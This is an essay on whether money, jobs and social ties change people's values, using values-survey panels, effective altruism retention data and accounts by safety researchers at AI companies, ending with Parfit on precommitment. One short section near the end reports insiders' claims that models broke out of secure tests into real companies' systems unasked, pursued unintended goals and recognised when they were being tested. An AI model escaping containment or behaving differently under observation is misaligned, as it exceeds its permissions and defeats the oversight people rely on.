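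The 12-year correlation of 0.44 probably exaggerates how much people's values changed. The correlation was only 0.53 between the first two surveys, which were a year apart, and it's hard to believe that people's values changed that much in a year. Much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation is probably noise from short questionnaires and passing moods. If nobody's values changed in the first year, and the noise was the same throughout, the 12-year correlation without the noise would be about 0.44/0.53, or 0.83.

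A ranking can't show whether everyone moved in the same direction, so Leijen and colleagues also looked at average ratings. These changed mostly among Millennials, the youngest generation, who came to care less about power and excitement and more about benevolence, universalism, independence and security. According to the study's statistical model, their rating of power's importance fell by at least 0.4 points over the 12 years, compared with a gap of about 0.26 points between men and women at the start. If individual trends follow a bell curve, the model's estimate of how much they varied implies that no more than about a fifth of Millennials came to value power more.

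The other project included people rather like safety researchers. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed highly educated German peace activists and sympathisers from 1999 to 2017. Their survey began in 1985 as a study of life under the nuclear threat. The activists were about 28 on average at the start of the 1999–2017 period. As they aged, they put more weight on helping others and protecting the environment, and less on success and power. A representative sample of Germans changed in the same direction.

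The activists' answers don't show whether they still worried about nuclear war or did anything about it. But they are some evidence that idealists don't usually come to care more about money and status as they get older. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* also found that people became less materialistic and self-interested with age. If Ruth came to value status more in her early thirties, that would go against the usual trend.

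Researchers disagree about whether life events change people's values. A 2009 study of Australian adults found that those whose lives had changed more also changed more in their values. *Continuity and Change in Values in Midlife*, which followed people for nine years from an average age of 45, found no such relationship. However, its measures were so unstable (correlations over time were between 0.13 and 0.23) that it could easily have missed one.

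### Do professions change people or attract them?

In 1987 the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider suggested that employees fit their organisations because people apply to places that suit them, those places hire people who fit in, and those who don't fit leave. If this is right, a profession could seem to mould its members even if it changed none of them.

Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues, in *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, tested this on police trainees in England. The trainees filled in Schwartz's questionnaire in their second week, after getting uniforms but before working alongside experienced officers. They already cared more about conformity and power, and less about self-direction, than other Britons their age. Nine months later, after they had made arrests and spent time in prisons, these three values hadn't changed significantly.

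This is good evidence of selection but only weak evidence that police work doesn't change people. Only 39 of the 81 original trainees answered the second time. These 39 had started out with much the same values as the rest, but the others may have changed more afterwards. The study was also designed to detect a change of about half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a smaller one. Changes in opposite directions could also have cancelled out in the average. The trainees' ratings of security at the two times had a correlation of only 0.12, and Bardi and colleagues suggest that some had come to value it more and others less.

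They ran two more studies in Britain, one comparing psychology and business students and the other following migrants from Poland. In both, people's values suited their new situation early on. The clearest signs that the new situation was changing people's values came from the migrants, whose home, language, friends and daily life had all changed at once.

One explanation is that a job leaves people plenty of room to pursue values it doesn't reward. A police officer who likes to think independently can still do that in a hobby. If this is right, the risk to Ruth depends less on her contract than on how much of her life changed when she signed it. If she moved to a new city, shares a house with colleagues and met her partner at the company, her situation is more like the migrants' than the trainees'.

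Most research on students is about whether their subject shapes their outlook. Economics students are the best-known case, because economists often assume that people act in their own interest. In a 2005 study by Gandal and others, Israeli economics students valued power and achievement more than other students did. But economics students finishing their degrees valued power and achievement no more than those just starting, which suggests that the subject attracted people with these values rather than changing students' values.

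But the beginners and finishers were different people. If studying economics made students more self-interested while the most self-interested left early for jobs, the two groups could still look the same. Israeli students also usually start university after military service, so they may know better than most students what suits them. An Australian study found no direct link between students' values and what they studied.

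Other results suggest that courses do change people's attitudes. Bardi and colleagues describe a study by Guimond in which engineering students began with much the same views on punishing criminals as arts and social science students, and grew more punitive during their degrees. Guimond and others also found that law students favoured social hierarchy more than psychology students did, and that the gap was larger among later-year students. That comparison again used different people for the earlier and later years, so the gap could have grown because students who disliked their classmates' views switched courses.

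Selection and socialisation sometimes work in the same direction. In one long-term study that followed the same people, those who chose to join the military were less agreeable than others beforehand and became even less agreeable after joining. But agreeableness is a personality trait and punitiveness is an attitude, and neither is a value in Schwartz's sense. Values are more abstract and probably harder to change. The lottery winners also fit this pattern, since they turned against certain taxes but kept their broader moral views.

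### Altruists who become less involved

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many consider advanced AI one of the most serious risks to humanity. Because some plan to do good decades from now, they have tried to measure how often members lose interest.

Much of this discussion started with an estimate in Joey Savoie's *Empirical data on value drift* (2018). Savoie listed 38 people he had met during his first year in the effective altruism movement, about five years earlier. He included only people who had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months, had acted on it (for example, by taking a giving pledge or running a local group), and had stayed in touch enough that he still knew what they were doing.

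He put 16 of them in a "50%" group, for people who gave about half their income or organised most of their lives around the movement, and 22 in a less committed "10%" group. Five years later, 9 of the 16 and 8 of the 22 were still at about the same level. The other 21 (55%) had become less involved, and many of them had once been very confident that they would stay altruistic.

With only 38 people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%, even if they had been a random sample. But the sample wasn't random. They were people Savoie had kept up with, and he thinks he tends to stay friends with the more dedicated. He also judged their involvement himself. Most of the 50% group who reduced their involvement apparently went down to the 10% level rather than giving up altogether. Ben Todd (2020) calculates in *More empirical data on value drift* that only about 2 of the 16 had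 dropped out completely.

Todd, who led the careers charity 80,000 Hours, collected several other estimates.

| Group | Period | Stopped being involved |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 team of the Centre for Effective Altruism (17 people, mostly volunteers) | 9 years | 18%, and another 12% less involved |
| Speakers at a 2014 retreat (24) | 6 years | 4% |
| Everyone else at the retreat (45) | 6 years | 20% |
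| People who took the movement's 2014 survey (about 1,500) | 4 years | About 40% |

The survey figure comes from comparing responses in two different years, not from tracking individuals. About 1,500 people took the survey in 2014, and in 2018 only 885 respondents said they had joined by 2014. Some of the missing people may have stayed but grown tired of surveys.

Todd concluded that about 10% of the movement's most engaged and socially connected members would become less involved over five years, compared with about 40% of people who had taken a giving pledge but did little else. He expected having friends in the movement to matter more than how dedicated someone claimed to be. The data fit this, but they don't show that friends keep people committed, because more committed people probably make more friends in the movement.

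Having a job in the movement may also keep people engaged. Of the 24 speakers, 20 were working for organisations in the movement in 2020. *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics* found that about 95% of people employed by such organisations were still engaged the following year, compared with 50–70% of everyone who had taken part in the Centre's projects. Someone whose salary comes from the movement is likely to stay engaged even if their values have changed. If Ruth is still working on safety in ten years, we can't infer much about her values from that alone.

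### What happens to giving pledges

Donations are easier to count than involvement. The charity Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income, usually until they retire, and to record what they give. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) found that 59% of pledgers recorded a donation in their first year, but only about 30% did five years after pledging. Those who kept recording gave about as much as before, roughly $8,500 a year.

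Most of the fall came early. The curve that Whitfield fitted to the data is

$$P(t) = 27.8\% + 31.6\% \times 0.52^{t},$$

where $P(t)$ is the share of pledgers who record a donation $t$ years after their first year. It falls from 59% to 44% after one year and 36% after two, then levels off at about 28%.

People who get through the first few years may be no more committed than they were at the start. You would see the same curve if 28% of pledgers were certain to keep recording from the start and each of the others had a 48% chance of stopping every year. The drop-out rate would then fall only because those likely to stop had already done so. Todd expects drop-out in the wider movement to slow down with time, and that could happen for the same reason.

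Pledgers may donate without recording it. When Giving What We Can surveyed pledgers who had recorded no donations in 2023, 28 of the 48 who answered said they had given to highly effective charities. But few people replied, and those who had kept their pledge had more reason to, so the charity tried again with 50 of the people who hadn't answered. All six who gave a figure said they had donated nothing to such charities that year, although two others said they had given something. Whitfield estimates that about 40% of pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023.

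Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation*, published in June 2026, reports that pledgers drop out even faster than previously estimated, and that those who stay give more over time. People who take a trial pledge before the full one are much more likely to keep the full pledge. The trial may build a habit of giving, or it may screen out people who would have dropped out anyway. The charity would have to assign trials at random to find out which.

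In 1964, volunteers went to Mississippi for the Freedom Summer campaign to register Black voters. *Retention in EA* reports that 11% of them were very involved in the antinuclear movement 20 years later, compared with 6% of those who had signed up but never gone. The post treats the 11% as equivalent to losing 42% of people every five years, which would be worse than most of Todd's estimates. But civil-rights volunteers who never joined the antinuclear movement haven't necessarily abandoned anything. The gap between the two groups could exist because the summer changed the volunteers or because the more committed people were the ones who went.

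### Leaving a movement without losing a value

None of these figures measures value drift as defined here. Someone might stop donating because they took a pay cut to work for a charity, even though they care as much as ever. Someone else might leave because they have decided the movement's methods don't work, which is a change in beliefs rather than values.

A mother made this objection in reply to Savoie. After she had a baby, people in the movement kept assuming that she no longer cared about doing good. She found this insulting, and nobody assumed it about the child's father. She also pointed out that members tell each other about many opportunities informally. If they stop telling new parents, the parents will become less involved and seem to confirm the assumption. Savoie agreed that changed values and changed actions were different, but he had used "value drift" for both, partly because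 he expected one to lead to the other.

Most pledgers who explained why they had given nothing in 2023 said they intended to give in future or lacked the income. In interviews with 18 people in the movement, 15 said they had not become significantly less aligned with its values. One who had become less aligned was temporarily living away from a city with many other members, and got involved again after returning. Another had come to value their own health more after taking on too much. But the interviewer found nearly everyone through the movement's own Facebook groups, where people who have lost interest are least likely to be.

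Asked why they or others might leave, 15 interviewees mentioned losing touch with the community and 12 mentioned competing values, most often family. Savoie's acquaintances had also changed for various reasons, including moving from university to work, changing cities, marrying and having children. Hardly any of these reasons involve a financial incentive to care less.

That counts against the idea that money is the main threat to people's altruism, but not decisively. Few people would say they stopped giving because they had got used to a high salary, and research on motivated reasoning suggests that many wouldn't know if that was the reason. Several of the stated reasons also involve new incentives. A graduate who starts a job gets a salary, a boss and new colleagues to impress all at once, so "starting work" could cover any of the influences described so far.

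People can also stay without keeping the value, and measures of retention still count them as successes. One interviewee sometimes felt that their work had little to do with animals any more and that they were doing it because of social pressure.

### How to study safety researchers

In the studies that followed the same people, average values moved slowly. If Ruth's values changed at the average pace of the Dutch Millennials, the importance she gives to power would fall by only about 0.1 points during her three years at the company. She would be very unusual if she had gone from dreading an accident to hardly minding one in that time.

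However, these questionnaires ask about broad ideals. Ruth could give "helping others" the highest rating every year while she gradually stopped making sacrifices for it. Concern about AI accidents is also narrower than any of Schwartz's values, and may change as quickly as the engineering students' views on punishment did. And the panels average over whole populations, in which very few people hold shares worth many times their salary.

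To find out whether AI companies change safety researchers, you would have to survey the researchers, starting before their first day. In a good study of drop-out, as Todd describes it, you choose a group in advance, record whatever might predict who leaves, and work hard to find every one of them five years later. Safety researchers who had left AI companies would be especially important to include, and the hardest to persuade to take part if they had signed agreements not to criticise their employer.

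The study would also need a comparison group. Safety researchers are often young, and the Dutch and German panels suggest that their values would change somewhat wherever they worked. The best comparison might be with people who turned down a job offer from the same company to work at a university or non-profit. They would still have chosen differently, so it would also help to look at events that neither the researchers nor their views caused, such as a sudden jump in the value of the company's shares.

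To tell changed beliefs from changed values, researchers could ask separately how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. They could also offer participants a choice that costs them money, such as how much of a real payment to give up to fund a safety test at another company. An independent team would have to keep the answers confidential, or current employees might say what their managers wanted to hear.

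A company with a small safety team might have too few people to detect even a worrying change in their values. Suppose people's answers at the start and end have a correlation of about 0.5, as in the Dutch panel. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one group's values had changed by 0.2 standard deviations more than the other's, you would need about 400 people in each group. With about 60 in each, you could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more.

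## Safety researchers at AI companies

Several safety researchers have said publicly why they joined or left an AI company, and colleagues have disputed those reasons at length. These statements are weaker evidence than a long-term survey, since people choose what to disclose and those who speak up may be unusual. But the researchers are in roughly Ruth's position, and at least one wrote down his views before the job could influence them.

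### Pay, votes and access

The day after Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reported that at least 400 early hires would be worth $100 million or more. Estimates of the total for all employees vary a lot. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined figure for about 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each. A few days later, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A.* (Fore, 2026) estimated the staff's gain at $430 billion.

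Even the lower figure is far larger than any prize in the lottery studies. Suppose Ruth has $40 million in her company's shares, and the price falls by 1% because the company delays a release. She loses $400,000, more than half the largest lump sum in the Swedish lottery that also paid monthly prizes. She may also be unable to limit her losses by selling. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that insiders still had billions of shares locked up two days after the listing, when the price had dropped from $111.50 to $88.30.

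Anthropic employees who kept their shares have done well so far. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* described a plan to let some employees sell shares at that valuation. By November, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

Employees also have some power over the people who are supposed to keep the company to its mission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust that chooses most of the board and is meant to consist of people with no financial stake in the company. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. People with millions of dollars in company shares could therefore help to overrule it.

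Anthropic seems aware that the money could attract the wrong people. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company has been asking job candidates what they would do if the shares became worthless. The question is an attempt to screen out candidates who care mainly about money, but they can probably guess the right answer.

The money may also influence people who have never worked for Anthropic. The company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and ABC News reports that non-profits are preparing for billions of dollars in donations. Anthropic describes the pledge in its filing as voluntary and revocable (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A safety researcher at a non-profit that hopes for some of this money also has a reason not to annoy Anthropic.

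Companies also offer researchers access to their work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who announced in 2025 that he was joining Anthropic, said that a key attraction was seeing directly how companies develop the most advanced AI, after years of writing about it from a distance.

AI companies can also offer prestige. Ngo (2026) says in *What just happened?* that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. But the prestige of these jobs depends on a person's social circle. In the discussion below Ngo's essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that in his own circle, working at an AI company badly damages a person's reputation.

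### What staff can say in public

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal the agreement itself. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, left that year because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign, although he said the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the terms became public in May, the chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and it released most former staff from their promise not to disparage it.

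Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021, signed the standard agreement when he left. He first discussed it publicly when asked about it in September 2026, and he disputes his critics' interpretation of its legal and practical effects. Whatever its exact effect, outsiders who didn't know about the agreement could easily have mistaken former employees' silence for approval.

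DeepMind, Google's AI company, had subtler limits on what its researchers could say. A former member of its communications and policy staff, who started in 2018, describes them in the discussion of Ngo's essay. Researchers asked about the risk of human extinction were supposed to say that such alarmism came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, and then turn the conversation to health or climate. Middle managers who didn't realise that human-level AI might be close resisted changing this guidance, and it took months of internal lobbying to change it. An outsider who compared researchers' statements before and after would have thought the researchers had become more worried, though only the guidance had changed.

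Terms can now be much looser, at least for some people. Carlsmith negotiated his before joining Anthropic. He needs approval for public writing about his work there, but can otherwise write freely about AI if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He still expects informal pressure, and says he will treat being unable to write as much as he wants as a strong reason to leave.

Some Anthropic employees have also publicly warned about AI while staying at the company. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade at over 10%. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning AI much more capable than people. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his comments and a similar statement by his colleague Samuel Marks. In July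 of that year, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down the automation of AI research.

### Ngo's account of how safety work advanced AI

Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, and has since left. He argues that researchers who wanted to make AI safe did a great deal to make it more powerful.

Many safety researchers at AI companies hoped to advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems can do). Ngo thinks this went wrong because it is easy to argue that a project will help. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the project, so someone who wants to do it for other reasons can always pick a scenario in which it helps.

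Such arguments can also build on one another. Suppose a theorist works on the hardest parts of alignment, an engineer develops practical methods that might help the theorist, and a manager builds a larger model for the engineer to test them on. All three say they are doing alignment research. If the engineer has a 60% chance of helping the theorist, and the manager has a 60% chance of helping the engineer, the larger model has only a 36% chance of helping with the hardest parts, although it is almost certain to be more capable.

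Ngo thinks this is roughly what happened. Around 2018, Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and others at OpenAI were working on learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. They saw it as a step towards supervising AI systems more capable than people. Ngo says that most of the later steps never happened, but that the feedback made language models much more pleasant to use. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, pushed OpenAI to build larger models. One of his reasons was that safety research needed them.

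By 2021, OpenAI was also working on WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. Some safety-minded researchers joined the project because looking things up might make a model more honest. Ngo describes WebGPT as the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose release in 2022 brought many billions of dollars into the industry. By then Irving had moved to DeepMind and helped persuade it to take language models seriously. Anthropic had also built an assistant in order to have a model to align.

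People at each company could tell themselves that somebody else would build such a system anyway, though much of the competition came from other safety-minded researchers who were reasoning the same way.

Ngo thinks most of the colleagues who might have challenged these arguments, himself included, were too afraid of criticising powerful people. He once downvoted a post that criticised the safety community's closeness to AI companies, and thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. He also took Altman's assurances at face value, and says he was "flinching away" from the possibility that they were insincere.

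One of those assurances concerned what AI researchers call an overhang. Suppose AI will reach its most dangerous stage in 2030 if companies push ahead, and in 2034 if they hold back. By 2034 there would be more and better chips, so the dangerous stage might last one year instead of two. Pushing ahead would then leave four fewer years to prepare before the dangerous stage, but that stage would last a year longer, giving more time when researchers have the most relevant models to study and governments are most likely to act.

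Altman told Ngo that faster progress would help in this way. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase the supply of chips that was supposed to be the problem. More generally, Ngo says, people defended speeding up whatever they were working on and assumed that something else would hold progress back later, but if people speed up the algorithms, the investment and the chips, nothing is left to hold it back.

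A commenter replied that the argument is about the pace of progress at a given level of capability. AI that arrives earlier will have fewer chips to run on, so the dangerous stage could still be slower. This is a fair defence of the logic, but Marks, who disagrees with Ngo about much else, also thinks the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in hindsight.

### The replies

Ngo has retracted one of his examples, a claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which drew other researchers' attention to how much language models might improve with size. Commenters replied that the work had stayed unpublished for about six months, and one said they had heard from a well-placed source that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo explained that he had based the claim on the fact that Amodei led the work. Inferring a person's motives from what their organisation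 did can easily lead to this mistake.

Christiano had already defended his work on human feedback in passages that Ngo quotes. He says that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. He also says that avoiding human feedback would have hidden how capable the models were, making progress slower at first and more abrupt later.

Ngo finds this suspect because of a result from Christiano's time at OpenAI. People preferred the answers of a model trained with feedback to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had learned from examples alone. Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that the smaller model had trained on the judgements of OpenAI's own raters, so the comparison probably exaggerates its advantage. Ngo agreed that correcting for this could shrink the gap greatly, but he still thinks Christiano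 should have mentioned the result. It remains unclear how much human feedback contributed to ChatGPT and how much this work sped up the industry.

Another reply did more to change Ngo's mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is as pessimistic about AI as anyone in the field, had praised one of the early papers on human feedback when it came out. He liked that the researchers had expected their measure of human preferences to fail if optimised too far, and had tested how badly it failed. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking the research was a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

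Christiano's decision to leave OpenAI and found a small non-profit for theoretical research is harder to fit into Ngo's account, because it is an odd choice for someone drawn to power and prestige. Ngo replied that people gain less from each additional year at a company, so it isn't surprising that some leave. But if his explanation fits both staying and leaving, neither is evidence for it.

Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, accepts part of the argument. He says he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that if those choices made things worse, he should change course. He doesn't think Ngo has shown that they did, because Ngo largely assumes that the benefits were close to zero. Today's models do much of their reasoning in ordinary language that people can read, and they mostly don't do the damage they could. Marks thinks safety researchers deserve some of the credit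 for this.

Ngo replies that he isn't trying to add up the harms and benefits, because he doubts anyone can do so reliably. He objects that people with a strong interest in one answer made the estimates. That is a good reason to trust the estimates less, but they could still be right.

Not everyone at OpenAI accepted the arguments that Ngo describes. One researcher there says he told colleagues at the time that looking things up online was obviously a poor reason to call WebGPT safety work. When OpenAI's heavy investment in speeding up chips later came to light, he says he responded, "I told you so". He worked under much the same incentives, so they don't seem to affect everyone equally.

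Ngo's critics have also applied his argument to him. One pointed out that his contrarian essays win him plenty of approval, perhaps more than he had at OpenAI. Ngo himself says readers should be more sceptical of him because he can act on his principles partly thanks to money and prestige from OpenAI.

### Joining and leaving

Carlsmith's statement is unusual because he published it just before starting his job at Anthropic. He thought the company was probably good for the world overall, but was less sure of this than he would have liked. He believed he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical Anthropic employee, and thought he might push harder for regulation. He named his salary, his shares and his new colleagues as possible sources of bias, and said he would keep his spending low enough that he could leave comfortably. But he refused to promise that his views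 would never move closer to his colleagues', because his colleagues might turn out to be right.

If Carlsmith says in 2028 that misalignment worries him less, we will be able to compare that with his earlier view. We will still need to know his reasons to judge whether the change came from learning or bias.

Christiano's case is different because he has no shares in OpenAI. In September 2026 he joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. The Foundation says he will also keep his government job.

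As a senior technical adviser there, he will recuse himself from every matter involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models.

Christiano said that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He doesn't think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it does what the situation requires. Ngo objected that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including himself and Christiano, to behave with less integrity. Christiano has asked people to judge OpenAI by results that outsiders can verify, which is also a sensible way to judge whether he was right to join.

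Jacob Coxon left Anthropic the same month. He worked on the pretraining team (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*, 2026), which handles the first and largest stage of training, and wasn't a safety researcher. In his announcement he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

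Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he left after four months, two months before he would have owned any Anthropic shares. He still has shares in OpenAI, but his warning covers both companies, so it is unlikely to raise the value of those shares. He also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety. He objected to what competition would push it to do, so his resignation is weak evidence about what it had already done.

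Irving later left DeepMind for the British government's AI institute. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he says he still thinks the arguments for doing safety work inside companies are correct in many cases, but that he "found them uneasy to live in day to day". An outsider might have concluded from his departure that he had changed his mind.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. According to NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026), his letter warned of a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. Many commentators suspected that the company had compromised on safety, but they may have read too much into his resignation.

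### Behaviour, beliefs, values or selection?

There is better evidence that incentives changed researchers' behaviour than that they changed their values. OpenAI's exit agreement and DeepMind's guidance both gave people reasons to keep quiet regardless of what they believed, and staff became more outspoken once such limits loosened.

The evidence on beliefs is more mixed. Ngo's memory of flinching away from doubts about Altman is a first-hand account of motivated reasoning, but he wrote it years later, after he had turned against the companies. Published risk estimates from company staff are not low, although we would expect them to be if working for a company usually made people think AI was safe.

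| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical machine-learning researcher, 2022 survey | Extinction or something similarly severe | None given | 5% |
| The same survey, asked about losing control of AI | Extinction or something similarly severe | None given | 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
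| Christiano, 2026 | The same | Three years | 15% |

The survey figures, which Nolan reports, come from the research group AI Impacts. They are four years older than the other figures and are based on different questions, so the table can't show whether insiders worry more than outsiders. It does show that at least one senior employee of an AI company will publicly give a high figure. To compare the two groups properly, you would have to ask them the same question at the same time and keep the answers anonymous.

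A high estimate of the overall risk doesn't rule out bias. The research on self-serving beliefs suggests that bias would show up mainly in whether people think their own company makes things better. Someone can believe that AI may well kill everyone and also that the world is safer because their employer is competing to build it. This combination is convenient for the employer, since the greater the danger, the more important it seems that careful people build AI first, but it could still be true. Carlsmith already leaned towards this view of Anthropic before he worked there, so his salary can't have caused it, though it might make him slower to give it up.

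Carlsmith's case also points to selection. He felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have joining some of its competitors, because its attitude to safety was closer to his own. People who think every AI company does harm mostly don't apply. Marks says that more senior employees tend to be more worried, the opposite of what you would expect if years of pay and company life reduced people's concern. But senior staff often joined early, when fewer people were there for the money, so they may have been more worried from the start.

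Departures could hide a change in the other direction among staff who stay. Ngo wrote in August that no Anthropic employee had publicly resigned over its decision to compete at the frontier, and he suspected that staff had gradually got used to it. They might instead have agreed with the decision, or left without saying why.

There is hardly any evidence on whether these researchers' values changed. None of them says they stopped caring about catastrophe, and Kokotajlo and Coxon both gave up money, or expected to, because of their concerns. Ngo describes wanting prestige before he joined OpenAI and finding arguments that let him pursue it, which isn't value drift. Researchers who did stop caring would have little reason to announce it, so public statements are a poor way to find them.

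### When the evidence changes too

Some of these people changed their minds while a lot of new evidence was emerging. Christiano says he now sees a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term, because capabilities have advanced quickly and alignment is still difficult. He points to recent incidents as evidence that AI systems can pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Marks mentions models that broke out of secure tests and into the systems of real companies, though nobody had asked them to. Coxon says models now routinely recognise when someone is testing them.

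Ruth's case suggested checking such claims by seeing whether people with different interests respond to the same evidence in the same way. Christiano has no OpenAI shares, Marks works for Anthropic, and Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested. All three say the danger is serious. Their agreement isn't fully independent, because their social circles overlap, but it would be hard to explain by money alone.

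Evidence can also make people less worried. Ngo says that many things have gone much better than he expected, though he attributes most of this to luck. A researcher who became more optimistic for such reasons would be responding to evidence, even if her shares in the company had also risen in value.

### What insiders can do

Carlsmith argues that AI companies can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as setting an example of how to test for danger, sharing credible evidence of it, and supporting sensible regulation. He joined Anthropic to help write the account of how Claude should behave, which is much easier to influence from inside. Insiders have sometimes accepted commercial costs. Ngo, for example, credits Anthropic for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT came out.

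People also listen to insiders because of where they have worked. Jan Kulveit, who runs a research group in Prague, replied to Ngo that Kokotajlo became influential partly because he had been at OpenAI. If he had been more cautious and never joined, he might have been right about everything and still had trouble getting noticed.

The case against working inside AI companies is older than Ngo's essay. Ellen (2024) argued in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* that safety work makes AI products easier to sell and helps companies recruit idealists. The careers charity 80,000 Hours replied that a job at an AI company, even outside safety, could be the best next step for some of its readers. A commenter added that if worried people stay away, someone less worried will take the job.

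That argument works best for jobs in which being worried changes what a person does. Whoever works there, companies will eventually fix faults that stop them from selling a product. If Ruth fixes such a fault a few months early, the main effect may be that the next model comes out sooner. She adds more by running a test that nobody else would have run, or by objecting to a release that her colleagues would have approved.

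Even Marks is sceptical of one common reason for joining, which is to influence a company's decisions. He says Anthropic's leaders have generally responded well to good arguments, though he accepts that they might have fooled him. But he thinks better evidence about the risks would achieve more than extra pressure from staff, and he expects employees to lose influence quickly as AI systems take over more of the research.

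## What researchers and employers can do about incentives

Suppose Ruth had worried, in the week before she joined the company, that the job might change her values. She could have signed away her future shares, or publicly promised to resign if the company ever released a model that failed its safety tests. Either would have been a precommitment, a step that limits a person's later choices. Whether it would have been wise depends partly on what right she has to overrule her future self.

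### Binding a later self

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

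In middle age he does ask her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might well refuse, because agreeing would seem to betray the young man she married. This is surprising, since we usually think people can release others from promises made to them. We make exceptions when something impairs their judgement. If you ask a friend never to give you cigarettes, she can ignore your begging later, because the addiction is affecting what you say. But the husband is asking because he has stopped being a socialist, and nothing is impairing his judgement.

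Parfit's explanation relies on a theory of personal identity. Roughly, a person continues to exist through bodily continuity and psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, and these connections can weaken. When they weaken enough, it may be more accurate to speak of an earlier and a later self, as historians divide English history into periods. On this view, the wife made her promise to the earlier self, who no longer exists and so cannot release her from it.

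*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) argues that if the younger and older selves are different people, the younger one had no right to give away the older one's land. If they are the same person, he can release his wife from her promise in the ordinary way. Beck adds that the wife has also had about twenty years to change, so on Parfit's theory she may not be the person who promised. She may not even be his wife any more, since the man she married no longer exists.

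The older man may also know more. By fifty, he might have watched a neighbour give land to peasants who soon lost it to moneylenders. In a later version of the story, which Beck quotes, the young man calls his future self "corrupted", but he can't know in advance that the change will be for the worse. Parfit (1984) considers whether people should generally expect to grow wiser or lose their way, and finds neither assumption more likely to be justified.

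Parfit also points out that if you can predict a particular change of mind, and you think it will be an improvement, you have in effect already changed your mind. Ruth could use this to work out how much to distrust her future self:

$$\text{expected bias} = \text{average of her predicted later estimates} - \text{her estimate today}$$

Suppose she puts the chance of an accident at 5% when she joins. She thinks the company's test results are equally likely to change her estimate to 2% or 8%. The average of the two is 5%, so she expects to learn something but has no reason to think her current estimate is too high or too low.

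Suppose she has noticed that people who take such jobs tend to become calmer, and she predicts that her estimate will end up at either 1% or 5%, with an average of 3%. If she thinks those people became calmer because they learned something, she should lower her estimate from 5% to 3% today. If she stays at 5%, she is predicting that the job will bias her by two percentage points, and she has a good reason to take precautions.

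This helps explain why Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, refused to rule out moving closer to his colleagues' views. He didn't think he had strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions. The experiments on self-serving beliefs give him some reason to mistrust them, at least about whether Anthropic does more good than harm. But a promise never to agree with his colleagues would have stopped good arguments from changing his mind, as well as bad influences.

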